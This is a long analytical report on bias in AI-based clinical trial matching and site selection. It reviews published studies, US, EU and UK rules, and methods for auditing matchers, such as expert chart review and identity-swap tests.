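Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, tested trial matching more directly. They added details such as race, income or homelessness to patient notes and had LLMs rank trials for each patient. They measured the rankings with NDCG@10, which gives more credit for suitable trials near the top of a list of ten:

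**NDCG@10 = (r₁ ÷ log₂2 + r₂ ÷ log₂3 + … + r₁₀ ÷ log₂11) ÷ the highest possible total**

Here r₁ is how relevant the top-ranked trial is, r₂ is how relevant the next one is, and so on. If only one trial suits a patient, a model scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

Ji and colleagues conclude that LLMs can produce inequitable matches, and they propose a training method called EquityGuard to remedy this. The table shows some of their scores for GPT-4 and LLaMA3 8B, a small Meta model, before and after this training.

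| Label added to the note | GPT-4 | LLaMA3 8B | LLaMA3 8B with EquityGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| White | 71.0% | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| Black | 73.2% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| Native American | 71.0% | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Low income | 75.0% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
| Disabled | 75.8% | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Homeless | 80.4% | 66.8% | 71.3% |

These scores are weak evidence of bias against any group. GPT-4 ranked trials slightly better for Black patients than for White patients, and much better for homeless patients than for patients with no added label. The trial-screening experiment would lead one to expect the opposite.

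Much of the variation may be noise. The three sets of matching cases contain only 58, 75 and 50 patient descriptions, and closely related labels got different scores. LLaMA3 8B scored 72.6% for "Asian" patients but 68.9% for "South Asian" and 69.2% for "East Asian" patients. Those differences of 3.7 and 3.4 points compare with a range of 4.9 points across all the model's scores for racial labels (67.7% to 72.6%).

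Still, as Ji and colleagues point out, small changes in a model's judgment can matter more when it ranks trials, and the larger experiment could miss this. Suppose a patient's only suitable trial has a fit score of 91 and an unsuitable one has 90. A label that lowers the suitable trial's score by 2 points moves it into second place, and NDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.63. A doctor who reads only the first suggestion would miss it. The trial-screening experiment is better evidence on whether LLMs apply criteria consistently, but a hospital that relies on ranked lists should also run identity swaps on those lists.

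EquityGuard itself seems less promising. It trains a model on three versions of each patient's description: a plain one, one with a single social detail (such as "African-American"), and one with more details (such as "African-American" and "low-income"). The model turns each version into a list of numbers, and the training penalizes it according to the distances between them:

**penalty = max(0, 1 + distance from plain to one detail − distance from plain to more details)**

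The penalty disappears only when the version with more details is at least 1 unit farther from the plain version than the single-detail version is. The training therefore teaches the model to treat a Black patient like an unlabeled one, but a low-income Black patient differently. If income is irrelevant to the match, all three versions should be close together.

This may explain the uneven results. With EquityGuard, LLaMA3 8B's scores for different races became nearly equal, but its score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%. The gap between its highest and lowest scores across the paper's six social labels grew from 26 points to 30. Mistral, another small model, saw that gap narrow from 23 points to 19, but its score for low-income patients fell from 73.4% to 56.7%.

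### Identical records, unequal patients

Identity-swap tests measure fairness by checking whether software treats two records the same when they differ only in a detail such as the patient's housing status. They can detect a problem that better documentation wouldn't fix, such as a model lowering someone's score for being homeless. But a model can pass and still find fewer eligible patients in one group, because real patients' records differ in other ways too.

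Suppose a matcher ignores identity completely. It flags 95% of eligible patients whose records are complete and 50% of those whose records have gaps. In this invented example, 90% of insured patients and 60% of uninsured patients have complete records. The matcher's sensitivity for each group is:

**sensitivity = share complete × 0.95 + share with gaps × 0.50**

| Matcher | Insured | Uninsured | Gap |
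|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 50% of eligible patients with gaps in their records | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 points |
| Flags 80% of them | 93.5% | 89.0% | 4.5 points |

The matcher misses 9.5% of eligible insured patients and 23% of eligible uninsured ones, even though it doesn't use insurance status and changing "insured" to "uninsured" in a record would not affect the result. The second row shows that developers can shrink this gap without treating people differently by group, for example by having the software ask for missing facts.

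A model that treats all patients identically can be less accurate for some groups, even when their records are complete. *Implementation of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Trials* describes models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The models were less accurate for younger African American women. Changing a race label would not reveal this difference, because it comes from the recordings. Researchers partly corrected it by setting separate thresholds for a positive result for subgroups, so two women with the same score could get different results depending on their group.

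Many people would reasonably object to race-specific thresholds, because the software needs data on each patient's race, which is sometimes missing or wrong, and because race is a crude stand-in for whatever makes the recordings differ. But without these thresholds, the tool will work less well for some women until somebody builds a better one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the gap and how soon a better model is likely to arrive.

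A group label can also contain medical information. In transthyretin amyloidosis, a misfolded protein builds up in the heart, and one inherited form is much more common in people of African ancestry. *Genomic Screening for Pathogenic Transthyretin Variants Finds Evidence of Underdiagnosed Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* (Carry, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports signs in health records that doctors miss cases of the inherited disease. A model that searches for undiagnosed cases might reasonably give a Black patient a higher score than a White patient with the same symptoms. The model would fail an identity-swap test, but it could find more of the people who need treatment. If a trial requires a confirmed diagnosis, however, race would provide no further useful information once the diagnosis was on record.

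### A wider search at Cleveland Clinic

The most encouraging evidence from real patients concerns the same heart disease. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-driven chart review accurately identifies potential rare disease trial participants* (2026) describes using an LLM system called Synapsis AI to find candidates for a phase 3 trial. In one week, the system reviewed 1,476 patients and flagged 46. Clinicians confirmed 30 of them as matches, including 29 whom routine recruitment had missed.

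Of the AI-identified patients, 36.6% were Black, compared with 7.1% of those found by routine screening. The AI-identified patients were also less likely to have seen a heart failure specialist (60%, compared with 92.8%). Routine recruitment seems to have found people who were already in specialist clinics, while the software searched records from 25 hospitals and 250 outpatient centers in Ohio, Florida and Nevada. The gain in diversity may have come from searching more widely, and staff with enough time to read the same records might have found many of the same patients. But staff rarely have that much time, so the wider search is still a benefit of the software.

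The numbers are very small. Eleven of the 30 AI-identified patients were Black. The release gives no total for routine screening, but its percentages fit 1 Black patient out of 14 or 2 out of 28. If the methods did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time with 14 routinely screened patients and 1% with 28.

Because Black patients have a higher genetic risk of this disease, a similar search for another disease might find far fewer additional Black patients. The higher risk can't easily explain why two methods of searching for the same disease found such different groups, and it makes the 7.1% from routine screening look even worse. The release doesn't give the racial makeup of the 1,476 patients reviewed, so readers can't tell from it whether the software was equally good at finding eligible Black and White patients.

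The software probably missed some eligible patients too. It was right about 198 of 200 patients it had excluded, which Cleveland Clinic reports as a negative predictive value of 99%. If those 200 were a random sample of the 1,430 patients it didn't flag, it missed about 14 eligible people. It would then have found 30 of about 44 eligible patients, a sensitivity of about 68%. The sample contained only two errors, so the number missed could plausibly be from 2 to about 50. If most of the missed patients belonged to one group, the figures for the patients it found would make the software look fairer than it was.

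Patients identified by the AI also don't always enroll. Seven of them joined before the site reached its enrollment goal, compared with 10 from 90 days of routine screening. Cleveland Clinic doesn't report the race of either group, so the number of Black patients among the seven is unknown. Martyn, the lead investigator, hopes the system will bring in patients from a wider area, but the release gives no figures on where participants lived. The clinic discloses that it has invested in Dyania Health, which makes the software.

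### Randomized comparisons

A randomized trial can compare AI with manual screening more fairly, because chance decides which patients each method screens. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes one published in JAMA in February 2025. An LLM tool called RECTIFIER screened half the patients for a heart failure trial, with a quick check by staff, and staff screened the other half by hand. Both methods had the same amount of time. The group sizes in the table come from Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment*.

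| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The AI-assisted group had nearly twice the enrollment, mainly because the software found more eligible patients in the time available. In the Dana-Farber experiment, by contrast, emails to doctors made no clear difference. One likely reason for the better result at Mass General Brigham is that staff there telephoned eligible patients directly. The callers didn't know which method had found each patient, so they couldn't favor either group.

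The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between people enrolled through AI and those enrolled through manual screening. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of only 54 participants could have missed a large difference. For example, if 4 of the 19 patients from manual screening had been Black (21%), compared with 2 of the 35 from AI (6%), the difference would not have been statistically significant. Three of the researchers hold equity in AIwithCare, a company in the field.

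At Mass General Brigham, both methods searched comparable groups of patients, and the people who enrolled were not detectably different. This is consistent with Cleveland Clinic's gain having come from a wider search. The conclusion is tentative because the two studies covered different trials, each within one large health system, and both had few patients in the relevant comparisons.

Ravi Parikh and colleagues tested how well staff judge cancer patients' eligibility with and without AI in another randomized study, published in Nature Communications. Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff with AI were 76% accurate, compared with 71% for staff alone. Each chart took about 37 minutes with or without AI. AI helped most with biomarkers such as tumor mutations, where accuracy rose from 81% to 91%, but it reduced accuracy on performance status,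 a rating of how well patients manage everyday activities.

Hospitals often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes, but Parikh's results show that this works only some of the time. When the AI was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who didn't, apparently because they trusted it too much. When it was right but staff doubted it, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Either error could affect one group more than another, though the published summaries don't test this. For instance, staff who don't expect a frail or homeless patient to suit a trial might be more likely to reject a correct suggestion.

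Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* says that prescreening errors disproportionately affect underrepresented patients, whose records are often spread across several health systems. This is plausible, and if so, a more accurate tool could help those patients most, but the institute gives no accuracy figures by group. The tool could instead mainly help patients with good records, since better reading of biomarker results doesn't help someone whose tumor was never tested. Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded the study, and Parikh discloses an ownership interest in Mendel in ASCO's *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*.

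## What the law requires of sponsors and of matching software

No US law requires a drug trial to enroll a representative group of patients or to open a site that rural patients can reach. Congress has mostly told FDA to study the problem and give advice. FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025) lists laws from 1997, 2012 and 2017 that directed the agency, in turn, to write guidance on including women and minorities, investigate how well trials included different groups, and write guidance on diversity.

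According to FDA's draft guidance *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024), sponsors testing a drug already must report enrollment each year by age, sex and race. An application for approval must present safety and effectiveness data by the same three characteristics, which don't include where participants live.

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) of December 2022 requires a Diversity Action Plan for certain trials, but the requirement depends on guidance that the FDA hasn't finished. The rules on software are even weaker. Almost none of these rules apply to the choice of sites, which most affects whether rural patients can join.

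### What a Diversity Action Plan contains

FDORA requires a diversity action plan for phase 3 drug trials and, where appropriate, other pivotal drug studies, but not for studies that only measure how well the body absorbs a drug. FDA Law Blog's *Under FDORA, FDA to Require Most Drug and Device Trials to Submit* (2023) explains that a drug sponsor must submit the plan by the time it submits the protocol. The law also covers most device studies, though FDA doesn't intend to review plans for small exploratory ones. Phase 1 drug trials don't require a plan, but FDA strongly recommends considering diversity from the earliest studies.

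The plan must state the sponsor's enrollment goals, the reasons for them, and how the sponsor will meet them. The sponsor must break the goals down by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. In the draft, FDA recommends basing them on the makeup of Americans with the disease. For a vaccine or a disease with little data, it recommends using the census instead. Sponsors may also aim to overrepresent a group to detect a difference in a drug's effects.

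FDA is flexible about the disease figures. For a drug that treats only bile duct cancers with a particular gene fusion, a sponsor can use the demographics of bile duct cancer as a whole if nothing better exists. This is practical, but it can produce the wrong goal if the subgroup's demographics differ.

The goals must cover the whole trial, including participants in other countries. Suppose a trial will enroll 400 people, 100 of them in the United States, and its goal is 11% Black participants, or 44 people. If the foreign sites enroll no Black participants, 44 of the 100 U.S. participants will have to be Black to meet the goal. The sponsor could open more American sites or open sites in Africa. Oyepeju Abioye, a physician interviewed for AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026), favors African sites because they would improve the data for everyone. But those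 sites would not give Black patients in Alabama a place to enroll.

Pink Sheet's *Diversity Action Plans Should Be Brief And Waiver Requests Filed Early* lists three grounds on which FDA can waive all or part of a diversity action plan: what is known about how common the disease is in the United States, the impracticability of following a plan, and a public health emergency. FDA must decide within 60 days, and an official quoted in Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Waivers Will Be ‘Very Rare’* expected the agency to grant few waivers.

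FDORA requires sponsors to plan for diverse enrollment but places very little obligation on them to achieve it, and the penalty for missing a goal is unclear. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill* notes that the law doesn't let FDA order further studies after approval when a trial falls short. According to the earlier Citeline report, a sponsor that missed its goals could face a public meeting of FDA's outside advisers or have to commit to more research. The law firm Reed Smith also finds it unclear how FDA would enforce the goals. FDA must publish a yearly report on whether trials met their goals, but only in aggregate, so the report need not identify the sponsors that missed them.

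### Why no sponsor has to file one yet

The requirement applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after FDA publishes final guidance. In September 2026, FDA still listed the guidance as a draft. Even if the agency published a final version on December 31, 2026, the requirement would not apply to any trial that began enrolling before June 30, 2027. FDA also said in the draft that it wouldn't expect plans for drug trials whose protocols it received during those 180 days, even if the trials began enrolling later.

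*FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* (Schneider, 2024) reported in February 2024 that FDA's draft guidance was already several weeks overdue. That same month, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2024) complained to FDA commissioner Robert Califf that the delay was also holding up enforcement of the law. FDA released the draft in June 2024, and the final version was due on June 26, 2025.

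In January 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order curtailing diversity, equity and inclusion programs, FDA removed its draft Diversity Action Plan guidance from its website without notice. AJMC reports that the page returned after a court order in February. Sutter (2025), in *Court Orders US FDA To Return Trial Diversity Action Plan Guidance*, reported another court order in July. By then, FDA had missed the deadline for the final version.

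Lawyers disagree about whether FDA has restored the draft. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues wrote in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (June 2026) that FDA had never restored it. The Front Room, an unofficial tracker of regulatory documents, found in May that FDA's page was online but its link to the draft didn't work, which probably explains the disagreement. Sponsors who want to follow the draft can still find copies elsewhere, including on an Ohio State University website.

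The restored page carries a notice that the administration rejects any "gender ideology" on it. The draft has little to do with this subject. It lists gender identity among the factors, such as disability and geographic location, that can affect access to care and trials.

In July 2026, news reports described Republican lawmakers pressing FDA to keep the requirement. The request comes from a House committee report of May 1, which accompanied a funding bill. Newberger and colleagues write that the committee directed FDA to continue implementing the law on Diversity Action Plans and to give guidance on overcoming barriers to participation in rural or underserved areas. Agencies usually follow such directions, but a committee report isn't law. According to LegiScan's *US HB8646* (2026), the bill passed the House 213 to 210 on June 4 and reached the Senate on June 8, the last action listed.

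Medtech Insight's *CDRH Report* counts 24 voluntary plans for devices in 2024, and Newberger and colleagues say that some sponsors have kept submitting plans since FDA removed the draft. But *New Balance Between Scientific and Commercial Practicalities for Diverse Clinical Trials*, an industry-written article in DIA Global Forum, describes a significant gap between the plans FDA has disclosed and current late-stage trials. Companies that volunteer probably already take diversity seriously, so their results would be weak evidence of what a mandate would do.

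Meanwhile, FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (June 22, 2026) announces changes meant to speed up trials at every stage, from the first application to test a drug in people to pivotal trials. The best-known part, Operation TrialBlazer, aims to cut 6 to 12 months from phase 1, partly to keep early research from moving to China and Australia. According to AJMC, the operation includes a faster application process, revised manufacturing guidance and a central source of help for sponsors.

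Operation TrialBlazer doesn't conflict with FDORA, because FDORA doesn't require Diversity Action Plans for phase 1 trials. The operation could give American patients more early trials to join. But phase 1 lung cancer research has been concentrating in the busiest US sites, and a faster application process gives sponsors no new reason to use other sites.

### Meeting every goal with city sites

Even if the requirement were in effect, a sponsor could meet all its goals without enrolling any rural patients, because it wouldn't have to set a goal for rural enrollment. In the draft, FDA says that sponsors "may" consider geographic location and socioeconomic status when they set goals, if the data suggest that these affect the outcomes under study. Sponsors should also describe any barriers to enrollment and how they plan to reduce them, which could include travel help or rural sites.

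A plan could discourage a sponsor from adding rural sites. In the invented trial below, the sponsor's goals are 11% Black and 9% Hispanic participants. The sponsor meets both with sites in eight large cities, then considers adding rural clinics that would enroll 60 more patients, 3 of them Black and 3 Hispanic.

| | City sites only | With rural clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 560 |
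| Black participants | 55 (11.0%) | 58 (10.4%) |
| Hispanic participants | 45 (9.0%) | 48 (8.6%) |
| Rural participants | 0 | 60 (10.7%) |
| Goals met | Both | Neither |

The rural clinics would add patients in every group, but the sponsor would have to report missing both goals. If the sponsor gave these goals to site-selection software as constraints, the software would reject the clinics, no matter how far their patients lived from any other trial. Setting the goals as numbers of participants would avoid this but still wouldn't give the sponsor a reason to open the clinics.

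MRCT Center's *Model Diversity Action Plan* (2024) leaves out geography, disability and income because researchers know less about how disease rates vary along these lines. The center wants that data collected and says the same principles apply to other kinds of diversity. The lack of data is a sound reason not to set a geographic goal for many rare diseases, but a much weaker one for common cancers, for which researchers already have a figure for the rural share of patients. A cancer trial of 560 people that matched SWOG's 19.4% would have about 109 rural participants, a goal that a sponsor could easily write into a plan.

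FDA has since given location more prominence, but only as advice. FDA's final guidance *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (December 2025) recommends ways to enroll a more representative population in drug trials. It lists "location of residency" as a demographic characteristic alongside sex, race, ethnicity and age, and also covers disabilities and other illnesses. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) notes that the guidance drops the word "diversity", which was the focus of earlier drafts.

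FDA's 2020 guidance on the same subject had already suggested steps for patients who live far away, such as fewer visits, remote contact, visits by mobile health workers and payment for travel. By naming residence as a characteristic, the December 2025 guidance also gives sponsors a reason to count rural participants and check whether a drug works as well for them. But it isn't binding, and it doesn't start the 180-day period, which depends on final guidance about the plans themselves. FDA's advice therefore treats location as a basic characteristic of participants, but the law that would bind sponsors leaves it optional.

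In *Empowering Patients to Participate in Clinical Trials*, a paper from the US health department, Kolbe and Bodie (2025) suggest policies to help people in rural and remote areas take part. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that in July 2026 FDA issued three final guidances on loosening eligibility criteria in cancer trials. They cover laboratory values, patients' ability to manage daily activities, and the waiting time after earlier treatment. Looser criteria could help some of the patients whom strict laboratory limits exclude, but not patients with no trial site nearby. With looser criteria, matching software would find more candidates without any change to the model.

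### Should plans be mandatory?

Supporters argue that sponsors won't plan for representative enrollment early enough unless they have to. In the draft, FDA blames underrepresentation partly on sponsors' assumptions about whom they can enroll on time, and partly on their failure to prepare a strategy in advance. A plan submitted with the protocol addresses the second problem, because the sponsor can still change its sites. Many supporters also see representative enrollment as a matter of good evidence. Francisco Beca, a former drug-company researcher, told AJMC that safety and efficacy data are incomplete if a trial doesn't mirror the real population. Martin Makary, who led FDA under President Trump until 2026, similarly argued that a recommendation for a population should rest on results from that population.

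Some want much tougher rules. Bob Zambon of Syneos Health, a contract research organization (CRO), told Pink Sheet that progress depends most on the FDA saying "either do it or we're not going to approve your drug". Such a rule would probably bring CROs more work, but he is likely right that companies respond to the threat of losing an approval.

Critics worry that diversity plans could delay treatments. Citeline's *Cavazzoni Appeals For Pragmatic Approach To Clinic Trial Diversity Plans* reports that Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of FDA's drug center, said the agency must balance diversity against getting treatments to patients as soon as possible. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Campaign Distracting From Health Equity Problems, Califf Says*, Califf feared while he was commissioner that the campaign for diverse trials was drawing attention away from wider inequities in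 health. His concern has some force in rural areas, where many cancer patients need better ordinary care, including molecular testing, before they could qualify for a trial.

The Trump administration objects to DEI programs and "gender ideology", which it calls harmful and divisive. It objects mostly to the language and purpose of such policies, and some Republicans have responded by defending the plans without the DEI label.

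As Congress wrote it, the requirement would probably delay few drugs and might not change much, because a sponsor has to write a plan and report on it but faces no fixed penalty for missing a goal. Zambon's rule would have more effect, but sponsors write their own goals, so they would have a strong incentive to set them low if missing one could mean losing an approval. FDA would then have to judge whether each goal was ambitious enough, and patients would wait longer for a good drug whenever FDA refused approval. A moderate alternative would be to publish each sponsor's goals and results by name, which FDA's draft leaves to sponsors' discretion.

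### US rules that reach the software

No US rule sets standards specifically for software that picks trial sites or matches patients to trials. Several general rules nearly cover such software, but each leaves something out.

FDA's main document on AI in drug development, a draft guidance from January 2025, covers models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA proposes that sponsors define the question a model is used to answer, judge the risk of a wrong answer, and gather enough evidence to show the model is credible for that use. The draft excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as allocating resources, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

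Site selection and recruitment seem to be operational tasks, so they probably fall outside the draft. One could argue that the draft should cover software that recruits only unusually healthy patients, because it makes a trial's results less applicable to everyone else, but a sponsor could reply that the results are still reliable for the people in the trial. FDA discussed AI for recruitment and site selection in a 2023 paper, but only to invite comments. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency published joint principles for AI in drug development, which are also not binding. According to AJMC, by July 2026 FDA had also asked for comments on AI in early-stage development.

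An older rule applies more directly. It requires an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee, to find that the selection of participants is equitable before a trial can begin at a site. If a hospital told its IRB that it would rank eligible patients by a model's prediction of who will keep appointments, the board could object that this disadvantages homeless people. But an IRB reviews a particular trial and the sites the sponsor has proposed. It doesn't usually see which clinics the sponsor's model rejected, or which trials the matching software left off a patient's list.

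The rule best suited to matching software comes from civil rights law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organizations have had to do two things:

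1. Make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure one of the protected characteristics.
2. Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

It is unclear whether this rule covers trial matching. The regulation counts health research as a health program, which favors coverage. But the rule covers only tools that support *clinical* decision-making, and the health department said that it doesn't apply to administrative uses such as scheduling or billing. A tool that alerts an oncologist to a trial for a patient who has run out of standard treatments seems clinical, because the trial may be that patient's next treatment. A tool that gives a research coordinator a list of patients to phone seems more administrative. A cautious hospital would treat both as covered.

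The first duty also depends on a tool's inputs, so a hospital could reasonably leave a matcher off its list of tools to examine if it uses no protected characteristic, even if it misses more patients with incomplete records. The duty more clearly applies to an LLM that reads whole notes, because it will often see a patient's age, sex and race. Yet identity-swap tests suggest that the LLM would probably treat a Black patient and a White patient with the same record alike. The general ban on discrimination covers both tools, but patients would have to learn that the software had missed them before they could invoke it.

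Section 1557 doesn't protect rural residents or poor people as such. If software misses rural patients in a mostly Black county, they may have a complaint based on race, but White patients missed for the same reason in the next county have none. The law applies only to organizations that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital but often not the drug company that chose the sites.

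Holland & Knight (2026) report that the health department's civil rights office amended its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the general ban on discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, in a final rule of July 23, 2026. The firm describes the rule as rescinding regulations. The rule can't repeal Title VI or Section 1557, which Congress enacted, but it may affect how actively the office pursues cases in which a neutral-looking tool produces unequal results.

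Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to tell users about any predictive tool they supply, including how they trained and tested it, whether it uses data such as race or social circumstances, and how they assessed its fairness. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include an LLM that recommends trials. But if a hospital buys a matcher from a separate company, as many do, the record system's developer doesn't have to provide this information about it. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these disclosures to reduce the burden on developers, so a hospital should check whether they still apply. Either way, it can ask for the same information in its contract with the vendor.

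### Europe, Britain and the international guideline

The European Union's general law on AI probably doesn't treat most trial-matching software as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties for permitted systems. Software falls into this category only if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment or has a use on the law's list. A tool that only finds trials is unlikely to be such a device. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. It doesn't include trial recruitment, and a trial isn't obviously a public healthcare service.

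The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that builds a matcher for its own study could rely on this exemption fairly safely. A company that sells one to hospitals has a weaker claim, because the service is commercial and some patients will use it to look for treatment.

If the high-risk duties did apply, they would usefully require developers to use data suited to the geographical setting where the system will operate. A matcher trained on notes from a Paris teaching hospital might therefore need further data before a developer could sell it to clinics in rural Romania. Under strict conditions, the law also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which European privacy law otherwise makes difficult. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission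 proposed postponing some of them until as late as August 2028.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires a protocol to justify the balance of participants by sex and age and to explain why any sex or age group is excluded or underrepresented. This requirement is narrower than FDORA's because it omits race and ethnicity, which many European countries don't routinely record, but it is already in force, while FDORA's is not.

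Regulators in the United States, the EU, Britain and many other countries share a guideline on good clinical practice, and its latest version, E6(R3), became final in January 2025. Under it, sponsors shouldn't exclude groups unnecessarily and should select participants who represent the people the product is meant to benefit, although early trials may not need such a varied group. This principle names no particular characteristics, so it covers rural patients as much as any others, but it sets no figure that an inspector could check. E6(R3) also makes sponsors responsible for ensuring that a trial's computer systems are fit for their purpose. An inspector might ask for proof that matching software applies the eligibility criteria correctly, but that proof wouldn't show whether the software finds rural and urban patients equally often.

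Britain has no general AI law, and its medicines regulator oversees software only if it counts as a medical device. New clinical trial regulations took effect on April 28, 2026, but they don't require a diversity plan because the government chose to promote inclusion through guidance instead. Public hospitals must consider how their decisions affect groups protected by the Equality Act, which covers race, age and disability but not income or where a patient lives. A London hospital would therefore have to consider how its matching software affects Bangladeshi patients, but a drug company that opened all its British sites in London would have no similar duty to patients in rural Wales.

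## Auditing site-selection and matching systems

Sponsors and hospitals have few legal duties to measure whether their software reaches rural patients as effectively as urban ones, so most will find out only if they choose to run an audit. Before starting, they should decide what question the audit will answer, which groups they will compare, and how large a difference they will treat as a problem.

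To test a matcher for bias, a hospital needs a specific comparison. It can check whether the matcher flags eligible rural patients less often than eligible urban ones, and whether it flags more eligible rural patients than staff find by hand. The results can differ, because a matcher that misses more rural patients than urban ones may still find more rural patients than staff do.

An audit also needs to measure the right outcome. A widely used US algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs, which made Black patients look healthier than they were. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* recounts that when Obermeyer and colleagues corrected this, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who judged a matcher against past enrollment could make a similar mistake, because the matcher would be scored as correct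 for rejecting any eligible rural patient whom nobody had approached.

Setting the threshold in advance stops auditors from picking one that the software happens to pass. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, registered a 5% threshold before testing whether LLMs change a patient's priority in the emergency department when the patient's gender changes. But a threshold also has to be achievable. *Exploring the ethical issues posed by AI and big data technologies* proposes that each major ethnic group's share of the sample should be at least its share of the target population. Because shares add up to 100%, one group can exceed its share only if another falls short, so hardly any real sample would pass.

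### Checking a site list

A sponsor can audit a list of proposed sites before it signs any contracts. If software picks 20 sites from 60 candidates, for example, the sponsor can calculate what share of each patient group lives within an hour's drive of at least one of the 20, then repeat the calculation for other selections from the 60.

| Site list | Urban patients within an hour | Rural patients within an hour |
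|---|---|---|
| All 60 candidates | 90% | 45% |
| The 20 sites staff would have picked | 80% | 24% |
| The 20 sites the software picked | 82% | 20% |

The software's site list leaves out 80% of rural patients, including the 55% who were out of reach of every candidate site. The list that staff would have picked leaves out 4 percentage points fewer. A sponsor deciding whether to use the software should care most about that difference, but one that wants more rural participants should first look for more candidate sites.

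This check takes few resources and catches problems while the sponsor can still fix them. It doesn't show whether a site has enough staff, or whether patients have a car or insurance that will cover the trial. Outsiders can do only part of the check, because trial registries list the sites that join a trial but not those the sponsor rejected.

### Checking flags against expert review

To audit a matcher, a hospital can have experts read a random sample of charts and decide who is eligible, without seeing the software's answers. The sample must include patients whom the software did not flag. The auditors then calculate the matcher's sensitivity for each group, along with its false-alarm rate:

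**false-alarm rate = ineligible patients flagged ÷ all ineligible patients**

*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* shows how the expert review works. Reviewers judged 341 patient-trial pairs, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Three LLMs had sensitivities of 83% to 92% when measured against these judgments. But the pairs came from only 85 patients, so if a tenth of those patients were rural, the rural results would depend on eight or nine people.

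Many hospitals review only the patients whom the software flags, which is much less work but can't show how many eligible patients it missed. *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* describes a search at a safety-net health system, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. A database query flagged 123 of 829 patients with breast cancer, and staff confirmed that 18 were eligible. Clinicians knew of 3 more eligible patients whom the query had missed. That gives a sensitivity of 18 ÷ 21, or 86%, which is probably too high because the roughly 700 unflagged patients may include others who were eligible.

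The same search shows why auditors should report the false-alarm rate along with the share of flags that are wrong. If the 21 known patients were the only eligible ones, the search flagged 105 of 808 ineligible patients, a false-alarm rate of 13%, but 85% of its flags were wrong because so few patients were eligible.

Of the 18 patients whom staff confirmed, 67% were Hispanic, compared with 29% of all 829 patients. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the query was equally sensitive for Hispanic patients. Showing that would require knowing the ethnicity of everyone the query missed.

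Expert review can also miss eligible patients. If a patient's tumor was never tested, or the result is in another hospital's files, neither the software nor the expert can tell that the patient is eligible. Both will reject the patient, and the audit will count this as a correct rejection.

### Changing one detail in a record

Identity-swap tests avoid this problem because auditors don't need to know who is eligible. The tests measure the flip rate, which is how often the system's answer changes when auditors change a detail such as a patient's race or home address.

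LLMs also change their answers when the record stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases through an LLM agent ten times each. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs of the same case. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so some models would fail a 5% threshold through noise alone.

Subtracting the noise from the flip rate doesn't solve the problem. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that on any one case:

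**expected flip rate = average background rate + (difference in the chance of a yes)²**

Suppose a model flags a certain patient 90% of the time with a city address and 80% of the time with a rural one. Two runs with the city address will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and two runs with the rural address will disagree 32% of the time, for an average of 25%. A city run and a rural run will disagree 26% of the time, so changing the address adds only 1 point (0.1²) to the flip rate. An auditor who looked only at flip rates would probably miss the rural address's 10-point disadvantage.

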